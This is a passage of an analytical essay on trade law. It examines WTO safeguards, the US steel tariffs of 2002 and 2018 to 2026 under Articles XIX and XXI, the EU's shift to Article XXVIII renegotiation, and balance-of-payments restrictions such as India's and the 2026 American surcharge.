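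The second test concerned causation. Investigators must show that increased imports caused the injury, and they must not blame imports for harm that had other causes. Sykes argues that this is "logically impossible", because the quantity of imports results from supply and demand and is not an independent cause. Suppose a country uses 100 units of glass a year, making 70 and importing 30. Energy costs rise at its factories, their output falls to 55, and imports grow to 45 to fill the gap. Imports have risen by half and the industry is in trouble, but the higher energy costs caused both, so the imports are not an independent cause of the injury.

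The question made more sense under the original Article XIX, because the tariff cut was the cause and investigators could compare actual imports with what they would have been without it. *Analysis of the 'Causal Link' Requirement of WTO Safeguards*, a 2024 reply to critics such as Sykes, tries to restore a cause of that kind by proposing that a government show that the unforeseen development, such as a cheaper foreign production process, caused both the imports and the injury. The government in the glass example would fail this test, which seems the right result.

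The third test, which lawyers call parallelism, requires the imports a government restricts to match those it investigated. This prevents the government from using injury caused by one country's exports to justify restricting another's. Suppose imports have risen by 100,000 tonnes, 70,000 of them from a neighbour that the safeguard exempts. The government must show that the other 30,000 tonnes were enough to cause serious injury.

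Governments defending safeguards against these tests kept losing. Bower (2002), in *EU foreign ministers back European Commission proposal to retaliate against US steel*, reported that by June 2002 panels had ruled against American safeguards all six times they considered them. Sykes (2003), in *The safeguards mess*, found that every safeguard from any country that had gone through a WTO challenge had broken the rules. Grossman and Sykes concluded that a government whose safeguard was challenged faced a "near certainty of defeat".

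Exporting states presumably challenge the safeguards they expect to beat, so the losses don't prove that every safeguard would fail. Safeguards that no state challenged also stayed in force, however weak their justification. But because every challenged safeguard lost, governments couldn't learn from the rulings what a valid claim would look like. If safeguards lose whether the emergency is real or an excuse, a government with a real emergency gains nothing by documenting it carefully. Sykes warns that such strict review could push governments back towards export restraints, though he takes no position on whether safeguards do more good than harm.

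### The steel tariffs

In June 2001 the Bush administration asked the International Trade Commission to investigate steel imports. Grossman and Sykes report that the commission divided steel products among 27 domestic industries. It rejected the case for protection in 15, accepted it in eight and split three to three in the other four. President Bush acted on the eight and on two of the ties.

More than 30 American steelmakers had declared bankruptcy in four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Rescinds Steel Tariffs, Says Aims Met*, but the president's advisers also saw a chance to win support among some 150,000 steelworkers. The same decision can have both economic and political motives, and an injury test covers only the harm to the industry.

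The tariffs took effect on 20 March 2002. As the White House's *Components of the President's Decision* (2002) sets out, the rates were:

- 30 percent on plate, sheet, tin mill products and ordinary steel bar
- 15 percent on reinforcing bar, welded pipe, and stainless bar and rod
- 13 percent on fittings and flanges
- 8 percent on stainless wire

Steelmakers could import 5.4 million short tons of slab, a semi-finished product, before a 30 percent tariff applied. The largest group of commissioners had recommended a tariff of only 20 percent on sheet, plate and ordinary bar.

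The commission had also recommended four years of protection. In *Proclamation 7529*, Bush (2002) chose three years and a day, with lower rates in the second and third years. The tariffs would therefore expire almost exactly when exporters regained the right to retaliate against a lawful safeguard. The extra day also meant that the commission had to report at the midpoint, as American law requires for any safeguard longer than three years.

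Bush exempted Canada, Mexico, Israel and Jordan, which had free trade agreements with the United States, and developing countries that supplied only small amounts of steel. His trade officials then published four rounds of exemptions for particular products.

The European Union (EU) prepared its retaliation within three months. According to the International Law Group's *Economic Sanctions*, the EU calculated that the tariffs affected at least €2,407 million of its yearly exports. Its own duties, of 8 to 100 percent, would raise €626 million, which it said was no more than the American tariffs would raise from European steel. The European Commission (2002) proposed duties of 100 percent on American citrus fruit, apples and rice from 18 June 2002, the ninetieth day of the safeguard and so the last on which the agreement allowed exporters to begin rebalancing.

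Article 8.3 allowed retaliatory duties in a safeguard's first three years only if imports had not risen in absolute terms or the safeguard broke the rules. SteelOrbis' *EU establishing retaliatory tariffs on US goods* reported that the EU would delay its main retaliation until 20 March 2005, or until the WTO ruled against the United States if that came sooner. According to a European statement in Scoop's *EU welcomes termination of US steel safeguard* (2003), the duties would cover $2,243 million of American exports and start automatically five days after such a ruling.

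Seven other WTO members joined the EU in challenging the tariffs: Brazil, China, Japan, Korea, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland.

| Date | Event | Days since the tariffs began |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2002 | Tariffs take effect | 0 |
| 3 June 2002 | WTO sets up a panel at the EU's request | 75 |
| 13 June 2002 | EU adopts its retaliation plan | 85 |
| 11 July 2003 | Panel rules against the United States | 478 |
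| 19 September 2003 | Trade commission submits its midpoint report | 548 |
| 10 November 2003 | Appellate Body issues its ruling | 600 |
| 5 December 2003 | Tariffs end | 625 |
| 10 December 2003 | WTO members adopt the rulings | 630 |
| 15 December 2003 | EU duties would have started | 635 |

The panel found all ten American measures unlawful. According to the WTO's case summary, *US – Steel Safeguards*, the Appellate Body upheld most of the panel's reasoning. It agreed that the US International Trade Commission had not adequately explained how unforeseen developments had increased imports of each product. Imports of flat steel, hot-rolled bar and stainless rod had been falling towards the end of the period under investigation. The United States had compared the first and last years, and the Appellate Body faulted it for not explaining the decline.

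The exemptions failed the parallelism test because the commission had made one finding that left out Canada and Mexico and another that left out Israel and Jordan, when it needed a single finding that left out all four. The Appellate Body reversed part of the panel's decision on tin mill products and stainless wire because the rules allowed commissioners to reach the same conclusion for different reasons. It declined to rule on causation for the remaining seven products because it had already found other violations, so the causation test, which Sykes considers impossible, did not decide the appeal. The United States lost largely because its published reasons were inadequate, and the ruling left open whether imports had caused the steel industry's injury.

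The tariffs lasted 625 of their planned 1,097 days, or 57 percent. They stayed in place during the appeal against the panel's July 2003 decision, as a spokesman had said they would in USINFO's *U.S. to Appeal WTO Ruling Against Steel Duties, Aide Says* (2003). The WTO does not authorise sanctions for past harm, so exporters had no claim for the twenty months of unlawful tariffs. In practice, the retaliation-free period under Article 8.3 also protected a safeguard that did not qualify for it, for as long as exporters waited for a ruling before retaliating.

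### Why the tariffs ended

Bush said the tariffs had achieved their purpose. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2003) reported stable steel prices, the lowest imports in years, new labour agreements and $3 billion of investment in mergers by the three largest steelmakers. The formal order, the White House's *Proclamation 7741*, gave a different reason for ending the tariffs, which was that changed economic circumstances had "impaired" their effectiveness. Neither document mentions the WTO ruling or the European threat.

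Officials disagreed about whether the threat had influenced the decision to lift the tariffs. Fox News' *Steel Tariff Removal Opens Electoral Struggle* reported that Robert Zoellick, the US trade representative, denied it had contributed directly. Deseret News' *Bush yields to WTO, lifts tariffs on steel* (2003) quoted a senior aide as telling reporters that "defiance had real costs" in exports, jobs and credibility abroad. The head of the steelworkers' union complained to CBS News of "economic blackmail".

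The dates fit the aide's account better. The administration kept the tariffs for almost five months after losing before the panel, and for eleven weeks after the midpoint report. It removed them 25 days after losing the appeal and ten days before the European duties were due. A recovering industry could explain why the tariffs ended in late 2003, but not why they ended that week.

Domestic steel users probably made it easier for the president to remove the tariffs. Carmakers and other manufacturers in states such as Michigan had been paying more for steel, and they also mattered in the coming election. But they had objected since 2002 without success. By late 2003 the president could expect to lose support in Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia if he removed the tariffs, and in Michigan if he kept them. Because of the European retaliation list, he could also expect keeping them to lose him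 support among textile mills in the Carolinas and farmers in the Midwest and California.

The EU had tied its threat of retaliation to the ruling, so the effects of the two are difficult to separate. In an ordinary WTO dispute, the losing state has a "reasonable period" to comply before anyone can retaliate. The EU relied instead on the separate right of exporters to rebalance against a safeguard, which shortened the delay to five days. The administration kept the tariffs after the July ruling, which carried no threat of immediate retaliation, but withdrew them within a month of the November ruling, which did. Most likely, the ruling gave the threat its legal basis and its date, and the threat persuaded an administration whose domestic reasons for keeping the tariffs had already weakened. The same threat might not have persuaded a president facing a deeper steel crisis.

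### Remedies as a price

In the steel case, the United States decided that continuing its breach would do it too much harm. Lawyers disagree about whether WTO remedies should pressure states to end a breach or allow them to continue it if they compensate the states affected.

Schwartz and Sykes argue that the WTO introduced formal sanctions to reduce the penalty for breach. Under GATT, formal sanctions were practically impossible, so angry governments retaliated on their own, eventually too heavily. WTO arbitrators can now reduce retaliation to the level of the continuing harm. When the United States proposed large sanctions over European banana tariffs, it argued that they were meant to force compliance and did not need to be precise. The arbitrators refused to allow anything "punitive". A losing state can therefore keep its measure in place and either compensate its trading partners or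 accept limited retaliation, as it could under Article XIX.

John Jackson, a leading trade lawyer, rejected this reading. He pointed out that the treaty describes retaliation as temporary and full compliance as preferred, so a losing state must still change its policy even if it accepts retaliation. Schwartz and Sykes reply that "preferred" is weaker than "required", and that the members would have set a heavier penalty if they had meant to compel compliance. Jackson has the stronger textual argument, as they partly concede, but their account better describes what a determined government can do.

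The steel case fits the pricing theory fairly well. The administration valued protection, the EU threatened limited retaliation, and the administration ended the tariffs when the retaliation was due. However, the legal limit applied to the amount of trade and not to the political damage, so the EU could increase that damage within the limit by choosing its targets carefully. Duties on goods from politically safe states could have covered the same value of exports while hurting the president much less.

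Brewster (2013) argues in *Pricing Compliance* that a fixed remedy can make breach less damaging to a state's reputation. This contrasts with the usual view, shared by Schwartz and Sykes, that a court makes breach more embarrassing by publicising it. If a treaty requires only limited or prospective compensation, other states may come to see the remedy as a fee and compliance as optional. A state that breaks the rule and then respects the remedy looks cooperative. Other states would see the rule as mandatory if the remedy removed all the gain from breach.

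The European reaction to the end of the tariffs, after twenty months, offers some support for this. Pascal Lamy, the EU's trade commissioner, said he was pleased that the United States had "decided to abide by their international obligations". He was praising its response to the ruling, much as Brewster would expect. But he called the tariffs "illegal" in the same statement, and the American aide had named lost credibility among the costs of defiance. WTO membership had not reduced breach to a choice between complying and accepting a penalty. The case cannot settle Brewster's claim, which compares the loss of reputation with what it would have been if the treaty had no remedies.

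If WTO rules let governments break a commitment as long as they compensate their trading partners or accept retaliation, governments ought to do so fairly often. Pelc (2010), in *Eluding efficiency*, asks why they don't do so more. The steel case suggests that they can often get temporary relief without compensating anyone or facing retaliation. A government that wants protection until the next election can impose a safeguard, defend it through an appeal and withdraw it before retaliation begins.

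Retaliation is also awkward for the importing government that imposed the safeguard. The retaliating country chooses which exporters to hurt, and those exporters blame their own government. Compensation would let the importing government choose who is hurt, but it would have to expose another domestic industry to more imports.

Compensating other countries openly makes more sense for a government that wants to keep a policy indefinitely. Schwartz and Sykes's main examples are the EU's banana preferences and its ban on hormone-treated beef, standing policies that a few years of delay could not have preserved.

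## National security tariffs and the relabelling of safeguards, 2018 to 2026

In March 2018 the United States again raised its tariffs on steel. This time the Trump administration relied on Article XXI, GATT's security exception, instead of Article XIX. Article XXI contains no injury test, expiry date or waiting period, and it gives exporting countries no right to rebalance.

Article XXI(b) allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and military supplies, or if the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A wartime measure should presumably end with the war, but the article sets no end date.

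Governments disagree about how much the words "which it considers" in the security exception leave to the state taking the action. On a narrow reading, the state decides what its security requires, but a WTO panel can check whether there is a war or an emergency. The United States claimed both decisions for itself. In April 2018 it told the WTO that its tariffs raised security issues that dispute settlement could neither review nor resolve, according to *Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products*, a case summary from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR). USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* also argues from grammar that the phrase about war and emergency describes when a member acts, so the exception protects the member's right to do what it considers necessary at such a time.

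The argument for treating Article XXI as self-judging is that few governments would let a foreign tribunal decide whether their country is in danger. The main objection is that the list of three situations would then have no effect, because a government could claim to be in one of them whenever it liked. Article XXI would then be the kind of escape clause that Bagwell and Staiger found worthless, one that a government can invoke without giving anything up.

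### From industrial decline to national security

The United States imposed the tariffs under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. The secretary of commerce investigates whether imports threaten national security, and if they do, the president may restrict them. The statute treats a weakening of the "internal economy" as a security matter, so officials must consider unemployment, lost skills and the welfare of industries that face foreign competition.

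The Commerce Department's report on steel reads much like a safeguard investigation. As Raja (2022) recounts in *US duties on steel and aluminium products held WTO-illegal*, the department pointed to rising imports, closed mills, falling employment since 1998 and lower profits. It argued that the armed forces and critical infrastructure need steel, and that a shrinking industry might not be able to expand production in an emergency. It recommended tariffs or quotas that would let steelmakers use about 80 percent of their capacity.

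Military needs for steel and aluminium came to about 3 percent of American production, and the secretary of defense wrote in a memorandum that the findings did not affect his department's ability to obtain what it required. He still agreed that imports based on unfair trading practices impaired national security. Both statements appear in the WTO's *China* (2023), a panel report on Chinese retaliation against the tariffs.

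Washington has changed the tariffs repeatedly since 2018.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium, with exemptions for Canada and Mexico |
| April and May 2018 | Canada and Mexico lose their exemptions; Australia gains one; Argentina, Brazil and Korea get quotas instead of steel tariffs |
| August 2018 | Tariff on Turkish steel rises to 50 percent |
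| February and June 2025 | Rates rise and exemptions end |
| April 2026 | 50 percent on the full value of steel and aluminium articles, 25 percent on many products made from them, and lower rates for British metal |
| June 2026 | Temporary lower rates for farm equipment, home heating and cooling systems, and mobile industrial machinery |

By March 2026 the tariffs had been in force for eight years, the longest they could have lasted as safeguards, and the rate was twice the original for steel and five times the original for aluminium. In November, Silva Santos (2026) reported in *Mexico Steel Tariffs Seen Lasting 8+ Months* that an S&P Global analyst expected the steel tariffs to last at least eight more months.

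In the April 2026 proclamation *Strengthening Actions Taken to Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*, President Trump credited the tariffs with raising the use of steelmaking capacity from 72.3 percent in 2017 to 77.2 percent. The use of aluminium capacity had risen from 39 to 50.4 percent. Neither industry had reached the administration's 80 percent target, so by that measure the national security threat continued.

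The tariffs also cover goods with no obvious military use. In August 2026 the Commerce Department was considering 14 more product types, including brass instruments, floor safes and fire extinguishers, according to Seol (설, 2026) in *트럼프, 금속 파생 제품까지 관세 확대⋯14개 품목 추가 검토*. The administration's general reason for covering finished goods is that importers could otherwise avoid the tariffs by buying the metal in another form. Some of its other changes fit the security argument better, such as a July programme that offers relief to companies that build, expand or refurbish American smelters (Singh, 2026, *Trump says he signed proclamation to adjust tariffs on aluminum imports*).

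Several exporting countries have obtained lower rates. The White House's June 2026 proclamation, *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*, generally sets a total duty of 15 percent on mobile machinery from the EU, Japan, Korea and several other places, while the standard additional duty is 25 percent. The April proclamation linked Britain's lower rates to continuing talks with Washington. This reverses the bargaining under Article XIX, because the exporting countries seem to be seeking relief.

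### Rebalancing against a security measure

China treated the 2018 tariffs as safeguards. On 1 April, 24 days after the American announcement, it issued a notice imposing extra duties on American goods. It notified the WTO that it was rebalancing under Article 8 of the Agreement on Safeguards. Canada, the EU, Mexico, Russia and Türkiye also retaliated. The United States brought WTO complaints against all six, arguing that it had never invoked Article XIX, so there was no safeguard to rebalance.

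The complaint against China (DS558) depended largely on the meaning of "pursuant to". The Agreement on Safeguards does not apply to measures that a member takes "pursuant to" a GATT article other than Article XIX. China argued that this excludes only measures that satisfy the other article, so the safeguard rules would still govern a tariff that had the features of a safeguard but failed the security test. The United States argued that "pursuant to" means "under".

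The panel agreed with the United States. Neighbouring paragraphs of the agreement use "conforms with" or "in accordance with" where they require compliance, and the French version of the disputed paragraph uses *en vertu de*, "by virtue of". Drafts from 1990 referred to measures "consistent with" or "taken in conformity with" other GATT provisions, but negotiators had dropped those words by December 1991. The panel also thought China's reading confused which rules apply with whether a state has obeyed them.

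China's reading would have made a false security claim riskier, because a government that lost under Article XXI could still have been bound by the safeguard rules. Under the panel's reading, a government can avoid those rules by acting under another article, even if it does not meet that article's conditions.

The panel examined how the tariffs worked rather than simply accepting the American label. It found that the United States had exempted countries with which it had security relationships, allowed exclusions on security grounds and provided for consultation with the secretary of defense. The panel said that the defense secretary's memorandum was relevant to whether the tariffs met Article XXI's conditions, a question it did not have to decide. Nearly all the evidence for a security purpose came from American laws, proclamations and statements to the WTO, so another government could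 probably pass the same test by preparing its documents carefully.

Because the tariffs were not safeguards, China had no right to rebalance, and the panel found that its duties broke the ordinary rules on tariff ceilings and equal treatment. China had objected that exporting countries have only 90 days to begin rebalancing, far less than a panel needs to classify a measure. The panel answered that they don't always have to wait for a ruling, since the parties may agree that a measure is a safeguard. If the parties disagree, an exporting country has to rebalance before it knows whether it is entitled to, and in this case the panel ruled five years after the United States complained.

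### The tariffs fail the security test

Four panels, each with the same three members, had already ruled in December 2022 on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye against the American tariffs. All four held that the safeguard rules did not apply because the United States had acted under Article XXI, and then rejected its defence under that article.

In *米国－通商拡大法232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, a commentary on the Chinese complaint, Kobayashi (小林) explains that the panel rejected the argument that Article XXI(b) is entirely self-judging. The panel interpreted "war" as armed conflict between states, and held that an "emergency in international relations" must be at least comparable in gravity. The measure must also coincide with the emergency. The United States had cited global excess steelmaking capacity, which the G7 and other governments had also discussed as a serious problem, but the panel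 found that the evidence did not establish an emergency of the required kind (WTO, 2022). The tariffs therefore exceeded the American ceilings without justification, and the exemptions for favoured countries broke the rule on equal treatment.

A state with a real emergency can still win under this test. In 2019 another panel reviewed Russian restrictions on goods in transit from Ukraine, found that relations between the two countries amounted to an emergency, and accepted Russia's defence.

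Together, the rulings left exporters worse off than if the tariffs had been safeguards. The American security claim failed, but making it still removed the exporters' right to rebalance. They could only pursue an ordinary WTO dispute, which is a slower route to retaliation.

### Appeals without an appeals court

That dispute procedure no longer concludes if the losing government appeals. The Appellate Body has lacked the three members it needs to hear a case since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. It has now done so 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and the losing government has no duty to comply until they do.

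The United States appealed the Chinese case on 26 January 2023, and USTR still lists it as pending. The law firm Wiley explained in *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* that the decision to appeal put the disputes on hold indefinitely, so Washington would not have to change its tariffs because of them. According to Third World Network, an American trade official told reporters that the WTO had "no authority to second-guess" members' responses to security threats. The United States also said it would seek an authoritative interpretation of Article XXI from the WTO's members.

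Panels ruled against both the United States and China. China appealed the ruling against it in September 2023, and neither government had to change anything. By then, the EU, Canada and Mexico had withdrawn their complaints about the American tariffs.

In 2003 the EU could tie its retaliation to the date of a final ruling, which gave the Bush administration a deadline. There is now no such date. Exporters can still retaliate without permission, as China did against the United States within weeks. But such retaliation has no legal limit on its amount, and it exposes the exporter to a complaint.

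The disagreement continued in 2026. Freight News' *WTO members review safeguard actions, exchange views on measures affecting steel products* describes an April committee meeting where the United States responded to several members that had requested consultations or proposed rebalancing. It repeated that its tariffs rested on Article XXI and that the Agreement on Safeguards therefore gave those members no basis for either. India replied that the tariffs had the characteristics of safeguards.

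### European and British steel after the eighth year

The EU and the United Kingdom restricted steel imports openly as a safeguard. Both used tariff quotas, under which a set tonnage enters at the normal duty and a higher duty applies to any further imports. Both safeguards reached the eight-year limit on 30 June 2026.

The last year of Britain's safeguard shows how little a government may have to loosen one. Britain told the WTO that it would loosen the measure by 0.1 percent from July 2025 (WTO, *Notification Pursuant to Article 12 of the Agreement on Safeguards*, 2025). For the EU's first quarterly quota of 187,671 tonnes of hot-rolled sheet, that is less than 200 tonnes. At the same time, Britain stopped carrying unused quotas into the next quarter and capped the share of some quotas that any one country could fill, which tightened the safeguard.

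The waiting period would have prevented either government from imposing another safeguard on the same steel until 2034. Both turned instead to GATT Article XXVIII, the procedure for permanently changing a tariff promise. A government using it must negotiate with the countries that originally obtained the promise and with the main suppliers, and consult others with a substantial interest. It is expected to offer concessions on other goods to keep the overall balance roughly the same. The government can go ahead without agreement, but the exporters may then withdraw substantially equivalent concessions, normally within six months.

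| Provision | What the state must show | Longest duration | What exporters can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article XIX, safeguard | Serious injury from increased imports | Eight years for developed countries | Rebalance, in some cases only after three years |
| Article XXI, security exception | A security need in one of the listed situations | No fixed limit | Bring an ordinary dispute |
| Article XXVIII, renegotiation | No injury or emergency | Permanent | Withdraw equivalent concessions |

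Article XXVIII resembles the payment schemes in the economic models, except that the government does not have to return to its original promise, so it can make a temporary restriction permanent if it is willing to compensate its partners or accept their withdrawing concessions in response.

The EU modified its steel concessions in July 2026, just after its safeguard expired. At the WTO safeguards committee in October, Japan complained that the change appeared intended to keep equivalent restrictions in place. Japan and Indonesia questioned whether it was consistent with the Agreement on Safeguards, while China and Australia objected to how restrictive the new measure was. Japan and Korea raised similar concerns about Britain. According to the WTO, the EU and Britain both replied that their new measures were not safeguards.

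The EU's reply is easier to defend than the American one because exporters keep the right to withdraw equivalent concessions under Article XXVIII, whereas the American claim denies them any right to rebalance. Japan's objection is still reasonable, because an expiry date has little effect if a government can continue the same restriction under another article the next day. But the Agreement on Safeguards expressly exempts measures taken under other GATT articles, and the panel's reading of "pursuant to" in DS558 would probably help the EU if Japan brought a case.

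The exporters have not yet shown what they will demand in return. According to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026), members agreed in November to give them six more months, until 1 July 2027, to withdraw concessions over the EU's change, so that this right does not lapse while talks continue. China also called for technical discussions on the proper use of Article XXVIII, noting that a growing number of members were negotiating under it. Some members were open to this, but others thought existing guidance answered most of China's questions.

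### Has escape moved to other clauses?

Safeguards have not become rare, even though Sykes had warned that strict conditions might simply lead governments to use other measures instead. Switzerland pointed out in October 2026 that the safeguards committee had 48 items on safeguard actions on its agenda, the most ever. Five members, Indonesia, Madagascar, Morocco, South Africa and Türkiye, accounted for almost 60 percent of the actions under review.

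This increase does not rule out a shift between clauses. Safeguards have become legally safer since 2019, because a government that loses before a panel can usually appeal and keep its measure. If governments respond to how strict the rules are in practice, they would be expected to use safeguards more. The American tariffs may also have caused some of the new safeguards by diverting steel to other markets and creating real import surges there. Many governments may be too weak to copy the American approach, since a small country that claimed a security exception for its steel industry could expect retaliation from larger ones.

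Counting actions is also misleading, because one American steel tariff can affect more trade than dozens of safeguards by small importers. A better measure would add up the trade restricted under each clause, product by product, and include antidumping duties. If strict conditions cause the shift between clauses, we would expect governments to change a restriction's legal basis when a condition starts to constrain them, but to leave the restriction itself much the same.

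The European steel measure fits that pattern closely. The EU still uses a safeguard for some ferro-alloys and has investigated imports of electrical steel under the same rules, so it has not abandoned the clause. It switched to Article XXVIII for a group of steel products the month after their eight-year safeguard limit ran out. The EU could have decided to raise steel tariffs permanently for reasons unrelated to that limit, but the timing makes this unlikely.

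It is harder to say why the United States chose Article XXI. The same administration had imposed safeguards on solar panels and washing machines in January 2018, so it was willing to use the procedure. But the United States had lost a WTO dispute over steel safeguards in 2003, which gave it a reason not to try them on steel again. Section 232 also gave the president more freedom at home. He did not need a finding of injury from the International Trade Commission, and he could set different rates for different countries and raise them later. He might have preferred it even if the WTO's safeguard rules had been lenient. Section 232 had been available since 1962, and the strictest safeguard rulings were about fifteen years old by 2018, so strict rules alone cannot explain why the change came that year.

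Records of the administration's legal advice could help to separate these explanations, as could the US response if WTO members restored effective review of security claims. Moving the tariffs back under Article XIX would suggest that the United States had chosen Article XXI for its lack of conditions. If it kept the tariffs as they were and ignored the rulings, the choice of clause probably mattered less than its determination to protect the industry.

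## Review by committee and outside experts: payments crises and methyl bromide

A security claim under GATT goes to a panel of trade specialists, who may rule years later. For two other kinds of emergency, treaties provide for review by experts in the problem itself. When a state claims a payments crisis, GATT members consult the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, a committee of specialists in crops, pests and fumigation reviews requests to keep using a banned pesticide. Both treaties rely on costly verification of the state's claim, and outsiders do part of the checking.

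### The payments exception

Article XII of GATT lets a member restrict imports to protect its monetary reserves, the foreign currency and gold it can use to pay for imports when other means run short. It may do so to stop a serious fall in reserves, to prevent an imminent one, or to rebuild very low reserves at a reasonable rate. Restrictions may go no further than those aims require. Article XVIII has a looser version for developing countries. Neither article requires the state to offer compensation. Governments have invoked Article XII dozens of times, according to the Economic Policy Institute, an American research group.

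A member must notify the WTO within 30 days of announcing a restriction and consult the Committee on Balance-of-Payments Restrictions within four months of adopting it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives the committee a statement on the member's payments and reserves (WTO, 2026). Under Article XV, members must accept the IMF's statistical findings and its view of whether a fall in reserves is serious. The IMF doesn't decide whether the restriction is lawful, and the committee has difficulty doing so because it works by consensus, which lets the state under review block an adverse conclusion.

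### India's reserves

India nearly ran out of foreign currency in 1991. In 1997 it was still restricting imports of about 2,700 categories of goods on balance-of-payments grounds, as it had done in some form for decades. The Fund told the committee that year that India could remove the restrictions fairly quickly. India offered to do so over seven years, but several members wanted a shorter timetable, and the committee reached no agreement. Most of the complaining governments later settled for a phase-out ending in 2003, but the United States took the dispute to a panel.

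India argued that only the committee and the WTO's General Council could judge a payments claim. The Appellate Body rejected this argument in 1999, so a member that blocks consensus in the committee can still face a ruling.

The panel questioned the Fund, which answered that India had held $25.1 billion in reserves in November 1997, when about $16 billion would have been adequate, and that it saw no threat of a serious decline in reserves. India complained on appeal that the panel had let the Fund decide for it. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the panel had also considered other evidence, including the published views of India's central bank.

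What counts as an "adequate" level of reserves is a matter of judgment, but India had over 50 percent more than the Fund thought it needed. The panel could therefore decide the case without knowing the exact figure.

India's better argument relied on Article XVIII, which says that a developing country need not lift its restrictions if doing so would require it to change its development policy. The Fund thought India could remove its restrictions by using ordinary economic policy, such as adjustments to interest rates and the budget. India replied that this would itself change its development policy. The panel and the Appellate Body held that using such tools did not change a country's development policy.

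India removed the last of the disputed restrictions in April 2001, almost four years after the United States first requested consultations. Developing countries still want to discuss the rules. In November 2026, members considered how to handle a Group of 90 proposal on them, according to the WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026).

### The American surcharge of 2026

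In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. He replaced them with a 10 percent surcharge on most imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. The U.S. Code's *Balance-of-payments authority* (2024) allows a surcharge of up to 15 percent under that section to address "large and serious" payments deficits, for 150 days or longer if Congress agrees.

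| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | President announces the surcharge | 0 |
| 24 February | Surcharge takes effect | 4 |
| 20 March | United States notifies the WTO | 28 |
| 5 May | Committee discusses the surcharge | 74 |
| 7 May | American trade court rules against it | 76 |
| 2 June | WTO circulates the full American justification | 102 |
| 22 June | United States makes its opening statement at the consultations | 122 |
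| 24 July | Surcharge expires and new tariffs begin | 154 |
| 12 October | Committee adopts its report | 234 |

The WTO dates the consultations to 5 May, while USTR's *WTO Remarks and Mentions* lists the opening statement under 22 June. Members evidently discussed the surcharge again in June, when they had the full American justification.

According to Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, the United States based its justification mainly on its current account, which compares what a country earns from trade, investments and transfers abroad with what it pays out. The deficit had reached 4 percent of national output in 2024, about twice the 2013 to 2019 average. Foreigners' assets in the United States exceeded American assets abroad by about 90 percent of a year's output. Income from foreign investments used to offset part of the trade deficit, but in 2024 the balance on such income was negative for the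 first time since 1960. The United States argued that the longer this continued, the greater the risk of a sudden and costly correction.

None of these figures measures reserves. Four members sent written questions in June, and most of them raised this point, as Kanth (2026) reports in *Trade*. Brazil asked which of Article XII's three conditions the United States was relying on, and how it had allowed for the advantages of issuing the world's main reserve currency. China asked whether any country with a trade deficit could now restrict imports. New Zealand noted that the United States itself traced the deficit to a gap between saving and investment, and asked how a temporary surcharge could be necessary to correct that gap. Türkiye asked why a measure meant to correct the whole balance of payments excluded imports from Canada and Mexico.

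The IMF had just finished its regular review of the American economy. *United States 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026) supports part of the American diagnosis. The IMF's directors were concerned about the size and persistence of the deficit and warned that foreign investors might abruptly shift their money elsewhere. But they judged the country's external position only "moderately weaker" than it should be. IMF staff put the excess deficit at about 1.1 percent of output, with a range of 0.4 to 1.8 percent. They recommended a smaller government deficit and more private saving, and expected higher tariffs to reduce American economic activity and harm trading partners.

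The Fund observed that American reserves are typically low by standard measures and that the dollar is itself a global reserve currency. A country that can pay its foreign bills in money it issues has little need for reserves. The United States cited the directors' concern in its submission to the committee, but the same review does not support the surcharge.

The Fund had been more helpful to Washington in 1971, when President Nixon imposed a similar surcharge. American reserves had fallen from $26.2 billion in 1949 to $12.2 billion, and Nixon announced the surcharge as he suspended the American promise to exchange other governments' dollars for gold. GATT's *Report of the Working Party on United States Temporary Import Surcharge* (1971) records that the Fund found the surcharge "within the bounds of what is necessary", although it preferred a change in exchange rates. The other members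 accepted that the payments problem was serious, yet all but one called the surcharge inappropriate. They noted that Article XII authorised quotas, not tariffs above the promised ceilings. (GATT's members extended the rules to surcharges in 1979.) The working party reported 29 days after Nixon's announcement, while the surcharge was still in force. He removed it in December, after the main industrial countries had agreed on new exchange rates.

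Governments disagreed in 2026 about whether there was a payments crisis, whereas in 1971 they had disagreed about the remedy. With a floating dollar, a large current account deficit no longer drains American reserves in the way Article XII assumes. The Hinrich Foundation's *Can the United States justify new global tariffs under balance-of-payments rules?* concludes that a large trade deficit alone would probably not satisfy the WTO test.

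American judges faced the same problem, because Congress wrote Section 122 with the events of 1971 in mind. Roll Call's *US trade court strikes down Trump's tariff move* (2026) reports that on 7 May the Court of International Trade ruled two to one that trade deficits and net foreign investment did not justify the tariff. The majority interpreted "balance-of-payments deficits" to mean deficits as economists measured them when Congress passed the law. The dissenting judge thought the president could consider modern indicators, according to HSF Kramer's *Tariff Alert*. China cited the majority's ruling in its questions at the WTO.

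The ruling did not stop the surcharge. It gave relief only to the parties in the case, and an appeals court suspended it on 12 May, as Gibson Dunn's *Section 122 Global Tariffs Invalidated by the Court of International Trade* explains. The appeals court later let collection continue during the appeal and criticised the trade court's "narrow interpretation", according to Supply Chain Dive. In December the appeal was still pending. By then importers had filed a proposed class action to preserve their claims to more than $31 billion in duties, as reported by James (2026), in *Trump's Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*

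### What ended the surcharge

The surcharge ended when the 150-day limit in domestic law expired without an extension from Congress. The WTO committee had not reached a conclusion by then. The United States had cited the limit as a reason not to reduce the rate in stages, telling the committee that the surcharge would be in force too briefly. When members met again in October, they noted that the measure had ended and closed the consultations.

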